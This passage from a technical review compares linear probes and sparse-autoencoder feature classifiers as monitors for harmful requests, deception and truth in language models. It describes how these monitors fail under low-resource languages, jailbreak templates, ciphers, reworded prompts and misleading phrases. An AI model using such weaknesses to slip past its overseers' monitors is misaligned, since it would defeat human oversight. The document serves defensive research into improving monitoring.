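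Both studies also used the silhouette score to measure how clearly harmful and harmless requests form separate clusters. For each request, let a be its average distance to other requests with the same label and b its average distance to requests with the opposite label. The request's silhouette is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the score is the average over all requests. For example, a request with a = 6 and b = 9 has a silhouette of 3/9, or 0.33. A score near 1 means the clusters are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

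| Language | Ivanova, Qwen2.5-14B | Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 0.389 | 0.496 |
| German | – | 0.241 | 0.218 |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | – | – |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 0.288 | 0.317 |
| Tajik | 0.065 | – | – |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | – | – |

Wang and colleagues argue that poor separation outside English explains why models answer harmful requests in other languages, but their figures don't fit this well. In Llama and the smaller Qwen model, Yoruba has a higher silhouette score than German, although both models refuse harmful requests far more reliably in German. Ivanova's scores follow the expected order more closely, but the Yoruba score is less than a third of the smaller Qwen model's.

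A low silhouette score is also weak evidence that a probe would fail. The score depends on distance in every direction, including thousands unrelated to harm, while a probe uses only one direction. Suppose harmful and harmless requests differ by 6 on average along one direction, and activations have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 1,000 directions. Two requests with the same label are typically about 44.7 apart and two with different labels about 45.1, so the silhouette score is only 0.009. A probe along the right direction would still separate harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.999.

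We therefore can't tell from the silhouettes which of the three faults affects a language, but the directions are more informative. Belarusian looks like partial merging because its direction is close to the English one but its groups are less separated, so an English probe would probably work there, though somewhat less well. Bashkir at layer 30 looks like a missing direction, provided that a probe trained on Bashkir would work at that layer, which Ivanova didn't test.

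### Probes trained separately in each language

One way to check whether the activations in a language contain the information at all is to train a new probe in that language.

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, trained a separate linear probe for each of 16 languages other than English. They trained each probe on 200 examples and used another 100 to choose the layer. The "single direction" in the title is one direction per language, not one shared by all of them. The study shows that linear probes can detect unsafe prompts in these languages, but it doesn't test whether a probe trained in English would.

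They report F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged messages that are really unsafe) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). With Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, F1 ranged from 0.75 in Arabic to 0.84 in German. These figures are less impressive than they look, because if half the messages are unsafe, a classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Probes on BERT-base, a much older model trained on English text, scored between 0.60 and 0.74, including 0.74 in Thai, which the model can hardly have understood. Llama's results are better, so its activations probably contain some information about safety, but surface cues and the high baseline may account for much of the score. None of the 16 languages is as poorly resourced as Amharic or Yoruba.

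*Minionese* covers lower-resource languages and has better-matched harmless prompts. It pairs each of 385 harmful requests with a version that replaces only the harmful phrase, so "inciting violence or harm towards" a group becomes "encouraging peace and support toward" it. Human reviewers checked that both requests in each pair had the same structure and length, so a probe can't use either feature to tell them apart, although it could still learn to distinguish unpleasant words from pleasant ones.

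The study trained probes separately in 18 languages on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. AUROC was at least 0.85 in languages from English down to Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, starting in early layers. In Yoruba and Zulu, AUROC approached 0.5 in late layers in all three models.

*Minionese* also compares the directions that these probes learned. The English direction was 40° to 65° from those of the other high-resource languages and about 85° to 90°, or nearly orthogonal, from those of the lowest-resource languages. The researchers infer that harm in the lowest-resource languages lies in a part of the activation space that barely overlaps with the English one, but noise could also produce these angles. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal, so if a probe finds no signal in Yoruba and its weights are mostly noise, its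 angle to the English probe would be near 90° anyway. Some of the 40° to 65° may also be noise, since even probes trained on different parts of the same data can learn noticeably different weights.

The researchers got a more useful result by adjusting one direction to separate harmful from harmless requests in English and, as far as possible, in the other languages. In Qwen2.5, harmful requests scored 9.7 higher than harmless ones in English and 5.3 higher on average in the other languages. In Llama, the gaps were 2.8 and 0.75. In Swahili, the gap was close to zero in all three models, but a probe trained on Swahili could still tell the requests apart, so the shared direction missed information that was available. This is the clearest sign of a missing direction in any of these studies. However, the researchers don't report an AUROC for the shared direction, and a direction with a small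 gap can still rank requests well if the scores vary little.

*Minionese* itself gives a different explanation for languages such as Swahili, which it calls "subthreshold activation". It proposes that the model represents harm, but that too little of this representation lies along the direction that triggers refusal. Aziz and colleagues describe something similar. This explanation and the earlier one lead to the same result for a model's own refusals, but the difference matters more for a probe. A new threshold can correct shifted scores, but it usually can't separate harmful from harmless inputs when they score nearly the same along the probe's direction.

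The results for Yoruba strengthen the suspicion that easy harmless prompts inflated the AUROCs in Aziz and colleagues' study. Their pooled direction, computed without Yoruba data, separated harmful from harmless Yoruba requests far better than chance in Llama and Qwen2.5. In the study that used matched pairs, even probes trained on Yoruba performed close to chance in the late layers of the same models. The comparison isn't exact because the two studies used different layers. But if the pooled direction had detected harm and not just the topic or style of the requests, one would expect probes trained on Yoruba to do better on the matched pairs.

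## Do probes survive changes of wording and format?

Rewording prompts within English avoids two problems of the language studies, because the prompts need no translation and the model usually understands them. Probes still often fail on the reworded prompts. Many failures on harmful requests seem to come from reliance on surface cues, since similar probes also flag harmless prompts worded like their harmful training examples. Studies of truth and deception probes give better evidence that probes miss directions, because researchers more often trained a second probe to check whether the activations held the information.

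### Harmful requests from another dataset

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a common method. They trained each probe on the last token's activation in the last layer to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of everyday instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two sets. The researchers then applied some of these probes, unchanged, to other datasets. The table shows the share of prompts flagged by probes trained on harmful prompts from BeaverTailsEval and harmless ones from Alpaca.

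| Language model | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) | Dolly (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.5% | 34.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.0% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.5% | 12.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.5% | 43.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.0% | 36.2% | 12.4% |

The probes missed most of the harmful prompts. The study reports accuracy at one threshold and no AUROC, so a shift in the probes' scores could by itself explain the low recall. A shift can't easily explain the last column, though, where the probe on Qwen2.5-7B flagged harmless instructions more often than harmful requests. When Wang and colleagues took the harmful training prompts from ForbiddenQuestions instead, the probes on four of the seven models did the same.

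Phrasing is a more likely cause. Both harmful training sets consist mostly of questions, whereas Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A probe that had learned to flag questions would miss harmful commands and flag some of the harmless questions in Dolly. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of phrasing in general, but not this cue.

In one experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions, but at most 17% after GPT-4o reworded them. The prompts were harmless in both tests, so the difference must come from the wording, which is a surface cue. The rewording may have made the prompts more like Alpaca's, which a language model also wrote, but that resemblance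 would be a surface cue too.

The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, was 84% to 100% accurate on the ordinary held-out tests. A probe could therefore pass those tests by using the same cues, though this doesn't prove that these probes did.

Reading a different layer hardly helped. Recall on AdvBench was 23% to 33% at the first layer, 32% to 46% at the middle layer and 34% to 43% at the last. If the probes had failed only because the model hadn't yet merged different phrasings, a later layer should have fixed most of the problem. The later layers may still have contained a direction shared across phrasings, since phrasing alone separated the training prompts so well that a probe could fit them without using that direction.

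When Wang and colleagues directly asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models correctly classified at least 96% of the harmful prompts and 99.8% of the harmless ones. But a model may compute something different at the last token when it has to classify a prompt than when it is about to answer it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues got good results from the last token after appending a question about harm, so the models' direct answers don't prove that the information was available where these probes read the activations.

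### Alarming words in harmless prompts

*False Sense of Security* used training sets in which wording revealed the label. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* instead trained its probes on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words. Each test held out one kind of safe prompt together with the matching unsafe ones, so the probe couldn't rely on words from its training prompts. The probes' AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93 across four base models, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. Training on prompts with shared vocabulary can therefore produce a probe that uses more than vocabulary.

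Much of this advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, which contains harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text classifier's to 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful requests and 29% to 42% of the harmless ones. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so a developer testing only those would have seen few false alarms.

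The scores had also shifted, so a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench requests. Overfitting may explain some of this drop, because the probes were trained on those XSTest prompts, and a probe usually gives its training examples more extreme scores than new ones. But a new threshold wouldn't be enough. Under the toy model's assumptions, the AUROCs on OR-Bench correspond to a recall of only 4% to 18% if the probe is allowed to flag 1% of the alarming but harmless prompts.

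The design doesn't isolate the cause of the poorer ranking. The probes may have responded to alarming phrasing, or OR-Bench may contain kinds of harm whose directions XSTest doesn't cover. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since they come from the benchmark's own moderation process. A new probe trained on OR-Bench would show how much linear information the activations held, although it could pick up new surface cues.

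The study mainly tested whether a probe still works after a developer changes the model. It applied each base model's probe, unchanged, to a chat version and to a version fine-tuned on answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The mean-difference direction for harm had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the DeepSeek versions, the old probe kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe achieved, whereas the angles alone predicted 82% to 86%. A rotation weakens a probe only if it reduces the mean difference along the probe's weights. The angles between languages in the previous section may therefore overstate the loss of recall.

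### Technical vocabulary in long conversations

A biologist and someone planning an attack may use many of the same words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports that technical terms in harmless discussions caused false alarms in probes that score a conversation as it unfolds. The training data already included many harmless scientific conversations, so the researchers attributed much of the problem to how the probe combines its scores.

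The earlier probe averages token scores over each window of 16 tokens and, during training, weights each window by the exponential of its score. If one window scores 6 and 99 others score 0, the first receives about 80% of the weight, and the probe learns to depend on short, striking passages. He and colleagues replaced this weighting with the average of the eight highest windows and added a penalty for uneven scores within harmless conversations. However, the windows overlap, so one very high token can raise 16 of them, and the eight highest may not provide independent evidence.

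The new probe still did better. On biology tests with Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.982. Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate rose much more, by about 36% relative to the earlier probe. An operator who sets a low false-alarm rate to avoid flagging biologists would therefore miss fewer attacks.

To isolate the effect of vocabulary, He et al. wrote 448 harmless prompts that put terms associated with biological weapons into crossword clues, typo corrections and similar contexts. Every probe had a lower AUROC on this set than on the ordinary biology tests. The new probe beat the old one by 1.5 percentage points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3. A language model fine-tuned as a classifier also did worse on these prompts, so this sensitivity to vocabulary isn't specific to probes. The new probe also still flagged some people who had asked only for tips on a game about spreading a disease.

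One result appears to contradict the failures in low-resource languages. A probe trained only on English conversations had an AUROC of 0.997 on non-English ones, the same to three decimal places as a probe trained on all the languages. But the harmful examples were attacks involving biology, and the harmless ones were everyday chats, so topic alone could separate most of them. The language comparison didn't include a harder set in which both kinds of conversation were about biology. On that set, the new probe's score on Llama fell from 96% to 68%, measured by a version of AUROC that counts only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%.

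### True statements that contain "not"

Truth is a useful comparison because adding the word "not" reverses the correct label and changes little else. Marks and Tegmark found in *The Geometry of Truth* that training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer to other datasets. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed that two directions explain why probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. A general direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". A polarity-dependent direction also separates true from false, but the order is reversed for negated statements.

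Suppose the general direction contributes 1 and the polarity-dependent direction contributes 2. A true affirmative statement is then (1, 2) and a false one is (−1, −2), so a mean-difference probe trained on affirmative statements has w = (2, 4). A true negated statement is (1, −2) and scores 2 − 8 = −6, while a false one is (−1, 2) and scores 6, so the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. If the developer trains on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the average is (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones, so w = (2, 0) and the probe classifies both forms correctly.

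Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the balance between the general and polarity-dependent truth directions changes with depth. At layer 7 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. Accordingly, from layer 4 to layer 10, probes trained on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, they worked on both.

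This is one of the closest parallels to merging for a concept other than harm. Early layers may represent whether a city and a country belong together, with later layers combining this with the word "not". An early probe would then use only the first feature, which works like a surface cue, and reversing the sign of its scores would make it fail on affirmative statements instead. Poulis and colleagues compared directions but didn't trace the units that feed them, so they didn't show how the model combines the affirmative and negated forms.

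A language model can make the same mistake as the probe. In *Represented but misread*, one of the two base models with reversed probes also tended to answer that true negated statements were false and false ones were true. After fine-tuning, true negated statements scored above false ones in both models, by 0.69 and 3.05 standard deviations.

Because these differences are large, it matters how a study defines success. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* counted a probe as transferring to negated statements if its AUROC was above 0.5. That criterion can detect a reversed ranking, but a probe could meet it and still be useless as a monitor.

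Changing the format around a statement can affect a probe as much as changing the statement itself. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, probes trained on the two formats had almost orthogonal directions in many layers, and probes trained on plain statements lost much of their AUROC at some layers when the question was present. Different wordings of the question produced similar directions, so the presence of a question mattered more than its wording. A control in which both formats ended in the same token gave consistent results in the layers where truth was easiest to detect.

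Poulis and colleagues also found an example of a missing direction. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A new probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations held information that the first probe didn't use. They suggest that the model checks two cities by direct comparison but has to count five, which would explain why statements that look similar need different directions.

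*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for correct answers in Qwen2.5-7B generally failed on new tasks. It also found that probes trained with a penalty that sets many weights to zero used almost entirely different positions in the activation vector for different tasks. This difference is weaker evidence of separate representations than it seems, because the penalty may keep only one of several positions that carry the same signal, and a different one for each task.

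### From one kind of deception to another

Deception varies in what the model says and why, so a developer can't produce every variant by rewording a few examples. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a common shortcut to train probes. They instructed a model to be either honest or deceptive, gave it the start of the same factual statement in both cases, and trained a probe to tell which instruction it had received. They then tested these probes on ten datasets of the model's own honest and deceptive answers.

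With a generic instruction about honesty, the average AUROC on Gemma-2-9B was 0.69. The best single alternative raised it to 0.72, and choosing the best instruction for each dataset raised it to 0.80. The last figure is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose the instructions using the test data, and the best of many probes will score well partly by luck. The largest gain still makes sense, because the instruction matched the questions. An instruction that described lying under pressure raised AUROC from 0.37 to 0.70 on questions where a model knows the facts but is under pressure to lie.

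Probes trained on each dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. In those nine, the activations therefore separated deceptive from honest answers almost perfectly, but the generic probe lacked the right weights. We would expect this if the generic probe were missing a direction, but some datasets may also contain a surface cue that predicts the label. Near-perfect results on held-out parts of the same dataset can't rule that out, as the harmful-prompt probes showed.

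The wording of the training instruction explained 71% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the choice of layer explained only 3%. Natarajan and colleagues compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of a 42-layer model, so they would have missed a large change in the early layers. The 3% figure therefore doesn't contradict the results on negation.

Explicit instructions may also make deception too easy to detect. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared cases where Llama-3.1-70B was instructed to deceive with spontaneous cases, where it had only an incentive. The directions for the two variants had cosine similarities of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance, so the variants shared part of their representation. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. The best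 result for a probe trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous deception was 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception.

A surface cue could cause this asymmetry. In the instructed cases, the prompt tells the model whether to deceive, so a probe can learn to detect the effect of that instruction. A probe trained on the other cases can't learn this cue because their prompts contain no such instruction. Luikham suggests instead that deception without instructions leaves subtler traces, or that noisier labels make a probe less likely to rely on details of one setting. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

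The gap was much larger when the probe also had to classify the type of deception. After training on instructed answers, it recognised only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of omissions, while classifying 99.5% of honest answers correctly. It labelled most of the deceptive answers as honest. A shifted score could explain this, since there were almost no false alarms, but so could missing directions for the two types of deception. An AUROC for each type would show which is more likely.

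Ying and colleagues found a more extreme problem when they changed what the user expected. To separate objective truth from the user's expectations, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement would violate those expectations, and labelled true statements as lies. A probe trained on these examples had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, meaning that it usually ranked true statements as more deceptive than false ones. This suggests that the probe relied partly on whether a statement was true and not only on whether it violated the user's expectations.

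### Evidence that fades before the last token

A prompt's format can also change where in the prompt a probe finds evidence. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) trained last-token probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on held-out harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak templates, which use role play or special instructions to stop a model from refusing. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe flagged.

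| Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests in templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Safe XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Doda then applied the same probes to every token. Doda could locate the original request inside the template in 279 of the 696 missed prompts. The probe flagged the request itself in all 279, but its score had fallen below the threshold by the last token.

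The same probes also gave a high score to at least one token in every safe XSTest prompt. A high score somewhere in a prompt is therefore weak evidence of harm, and it doesn't show that the probe detected the harm and then lost it. Taking the maximum score across tokens would catch every jailbreak but also flag every safe prompt. The false alarms on technical terms reported by He and colleagues are a milder form of this problem. Using only the last token's score has the opposite weakness, because it can miss harmful prompts.

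Doda also checked whether the probes discard a direction that separates the missed jailbreaks from harmless prompts. These probes first compress an activation of 4,096 numbers into 64, so they can respond only to directions within a 64-dimensional part of the activation space. That part contained 9.0% to 12.6% of the squared length of the direction separating plain harmful prompts from harmless ones, but only 2.4% to 3.5% for the direction separating missed jailbreaks from harmless prompts. A random direction would have about 64/4,096, or 1.6%, of its squared length there, so the probes keep only slightly more of the missed-jailbreak direction than chance would predict.

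The selection of prompts explains some of this. Doda computed the second direction from jailbreaks that the probe had missed, which would differ little from harmless prompts in the part of the space that the probe uses. The direction also includes everything else that distinguishes a role-play template from an ordinary prompt, such as length and style, so it isn't necessarily a direction for harm.

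Giving the probes more capacity made little difference. When Doda widened the compressed layer from 64 numbers to 1,024, recall on wrapped requests rose from 72% to 78% in Llama and stayed near 87% in Mistral, but fell from 64% to 56% in OLMo. This fits the earlier argument that probes don't learn to cover variants absent from their training data. The training set had no wrapped requests, so the larger probes had no examples of them to learn from.

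A detector that followed the whole sequence did better than the probes. Doda fitted one statistical model to the token-by-token activations of plain harmful prompts and another to those of harmless prompts, then compared how well each matched a new prompt. This method caught 90% to 94% of the jailbreaks that the probes had missed and flagged only 6% to 15% of the safe XSTest prompts. But the main tests had no harmless requests in the same templates, so we can't calculate an AUROC for the wrapped prompts or tell whether the new detector responded to the harm or to the template. We also can't tell how much of the probes' original failure came from a shift in their scores.

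### Ciphers before and after the model can read them

An experiment with ciphers by He and colleagues shows more clearly whether a failure comes from the probe or from the language model. They encoded conversations with five ciphers that scramble or replace letters, then applied probes trained on plain text. With the original Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.67. When they fine-tuned the language model to read each cipher and left the probes unchanged, AUROC rose to between 0.96 and 0.99.

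The probes therefore already had useful weights, and most of the original failure happened because the model could not read the text. Once it could read the cipher, the encoded conversations activated a direction that the probes already used, as in the toy model after merging. The plain-text AUROC of 0.999 suggests that the harmless examples were easy to tell apart from the harmful ones, so this shared direction may represent a dangerous topic more than harmful intent. The experiment gave the model many examples of each cipher, so the result may not hold for encodings that a model has rarely seen.

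### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues report the most encouraging results on unfamiliar formats. Their probes, trained on messages written by GPT-4o, had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six other datasets, five of them written by people. The datasets included doctors' notes, conversations between doctors and patients, posts about mental health, and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The probes therefore still ranked texts well despite large changes in length, style and subject.

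GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test messages, and the researchers' own checks on samples mostly agreed with its labels. The researchers removed messages that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence, which made the test somewhat easier than real traffic. Even so, the best probe caught fewer than half of the high-stakes messages at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Performance also varies widely between datasets, which the average doesn't show. Using the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues trained similar probes on the same data. On their measure of performance at low false-alarm rates, a probe that averages over all tokens scored 98% on the doctor–patient conversations but 23% on Aya Redteaming, a multilingual set of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The datasets differ in subject and difficulty as well as language, so the result doesn't show which of these caused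 the gap.

McKenzie and colleagues wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand and found some surface cues that misled the probe. It classified a harmless question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when they removed the word "emergency". References to "responsible money laundering" could make it classify a high-stakes prompt as low-stakes. A request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary, followed by instructions for harassing people, scored lower than the harmful part would have on its own. The travel request may have diluted the signal when the probe combined its token scores, which is a different fault from being misled by a word.

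Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the test datasets' separate development sets improved the probes, and with more examples they beat the best prompted language model. The improvement was in AUROC, so a shift in scores can't explain it. The activations held useful information that the probes hadn't learned to use from the synthetic training data, although the probes may also have learned surface cues specific to each dataset from the new examples.

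## Do monitors built on interpretable features cover more variants?

A developer can also build a monitor by first breaking the activations into interpretable features. If one feature responds to harmful requests in every language and format, a monitor that relies on it should catch variants missing from its training data. A 2024 experiment gave this idea some support, but ordinary probes did better in most later comparisons.

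### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, write its two steps as

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first step turns the activation a into f, a list of feature strengths. Each row of W_enc works like a linear probe for one feature, and in the simplest version σ replaces negative results with zero. The second step multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to give â, an approximation of a. Training reduces the gap between a and â while penalising active features, so only a few are active at once. Tillman and Mossing trained a sparse autoencoder for GPT-4o with roughly half a million features, of which 64 are active on each token. The features aren't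 labelled in advance, so researchers name them after training by reading the text that activates them most.

The simplest monitor flags a message when one named feature is active. The other kind is a classifier trained on many features, usually logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets most weights to zero.

The toy model shows why this penalty could help. After merging (Case B), an ideal autoencoder would represent an English request as the English feature at strength 3 and the merged feature at strength 4. French requests would have the French feature instead of the English one. Suppose the classifier must give every training request a score of 12. It can put a weight of 3 on the merged feature, or a weight of 4 on each of the English and French features. The penalty is 3 in the first case and 8 in the second, so the classifier uses only the merged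 feature, and a Swahili request also scores 12. The ordinary probe spread its weight over all three directions and did worse on Swahili.

Before merging (Case A), features don't help with an absent variant, because a Swahili feature that is never active in training gets no weight. But they can help once the developer has examples of every variant. With ten unmerged variants, a single linear probe caught only 33% of each variant. A monitor that flags a request when any of ten features passes its own threshold could catch over 99% at the same 1% false-alarm rate, because noise along the other nine directions no longer adds to each feature's score. Both results assume that the autoencoder's features match the model's own units.

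### An early result on bioweapons prompts

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested classifiers for harmful prompts related to bioweapons. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts, using activations from the middle layer of a small research model and of Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature classifier used each feature's maximum activation across the prompt. They asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary findings at a lab meeting.

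The most relevant test set consisted of synthetic prompts translated into several languages and encodings, including Korean, Hebrew and base64. The feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for a classifier on raw activations. The gap was smaller on the untranslated prompts. Putting a harmless question about pneumonia into text-message spelling also changed the raw-activation classifier's label but not the feature classifier's. On prompts written by people, however, the raw-activation classifier did slightly better in Claude 3 Sonnet.

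Inspecting the features then exposed a problem with the training data. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to requests for academic formatting. It was active in 10–15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless. When Bricken and colleagues added such requests to 300 harmful prompts, both classifiers rated almost all of them as harmless. The feature classifier was therefore no safer against this cue, but its features had allowed the researchers to find the cue. Phrases they found by inspecting the raw activations misled the classifiers far less.

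Some of the 0.96 on translated prompts may also come from the formatting cue, if it remained after translation, because the translated set was one of the three in which the formatting feature was active mostly on harmless prompts. When the researchers removed the feature and retrained the classifier, performance fell on several synthetic sets but not on the prompts written by people.

The comparison may also have put raw activations at a disadvantage. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that the baseline took the maximum of each number in the activation across all tokens. For a feature, the maximum shows whether it was active anywhere. For raw activations, taking the maximum can erase the information along a direction that a probe reads. If a probe has weights (1, −1), a token with activation (2, 0) scores 2 and a token with (0, 2) scores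 −2, but the maximum of each number gives (2, 2), which scores 0. When Kantamneni and colleagues added probes that learn how much weight to give each token, the share of datasets on which features did better fell from 19.6% to 8.7%.

### One feature may not mean the same thing in every language

A monitor that uses a single feature depends on that feature keeping its meaning. An informal analysis posted on a forum found a feature in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, that predicted refusal in English but compliance in Japanese. Its standardised coefficient was +0.98 in English and −0.79 in Japanese. Many other features that predicted refusal in English stopped predicting it in Japanese, Dutch or Spanish.

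This is weak evidence that features change meaning. The analysis used one small model and 200 pairs of prompts, with machine translations that no human had checked. It also covered about 16,000 features, and a search that large can turn up hundreds of chance correlations in English that would disappear in any other language. The Japanese reversal is harder to explain by chance, but it was picked from dozens of features in three languages. Another model judged refusals from only the first 30 tokens of each answer, which may have cut off some Japanese answers before they reached the refusal. A feature that predicts refusal also doesn't necessarily detect harm.

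Kantamneni and colleagues give a clearer example of a feature that covers only some languages. One feature in Gemma-2-9B detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The feature was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one.

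### Splitting and absorption

As with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a feature limited to English may come from the dictionary rather than from a separate unit in the model. One cause is feature splitting, in which a concept with one feature in a small dictionary has several narrower features in a larger one. For example, a "mathematics" feature might split into "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin and colleagues found an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B with one feature for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". A developer can manage splitting by finding all the parts, but a monitor that uses only one part will miss the variants covered by the others.

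Absorption is harder to notice. The same family of autoencoders had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short", which had a separate feature that represented the first letter instead. The direction of the "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with that of an ordinary probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general feature's. But the "short" feature was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Switching it off made the model worse at naming the first letter. After the researchers removed the part of the feature along the probe's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

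This happens because the training objective penalises the total strength of the active features. Any text that contains "short" also contains a word starting with S. Suppose each of these two facts adds 1 to the activation along its own direction, and the directions are orthogonal. Representing them with two features takes a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions gives an equally good reconstruction at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Because the penalty is lower, training favours silencing the general feature whenever the specific one is active.

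Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data whose true features they knew. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one feature appeared only alongside another, the autoencoder learned a general feature that did not activate whenever the specific one was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting, and they found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. No autoencoder's feature recognised first letters as well as an ordinary probe did.

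Harmful intent is very different from first letters, but it has the same hierarchy: every request for help with a weapon is also a harmful request. In Case B of the toy model, an autoencoder could learn a "harmful request in Swahili" feature that absorbs the merged direction. The general harm feature would then not activate on harmful Swahili requests. A feature classifier trained on English and French would miss nearly all of these requests, although the ordinary probe catches 89% of them from the same activations. The model would appear to lack a harm direction shared across languages, when the autoencoder had only hidden it.

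### Which kind of probe copes better with new variants?

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that using features made detection of unfamiliar jailbreaks worse, although they had expected it to help. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B with harmful requests, some in jailbreak templates, and harmless prompts. Some of the harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked the model to do something like count the words. They then tested the probes on new datasets of jailbreaks and harmless tasks, where an ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999. The best single feature couldn't fit the training data. A classifier with about 20 features fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on the new datasets.

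Part of the reason is that the autoencoder's approximation of the model's activations leaves out useful information. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on this approximation instead of the original activations, AUROC fell by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by about 0.04 to 0.05 on the new ones.

Features did help the researchers clean the data. Using a feature for question marks, they found that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. Surface cues like this mislead ordinary probes too. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, so the features account for some of the ordinary probe's success. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar cues without features, by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and reading the parts where it scored highest.

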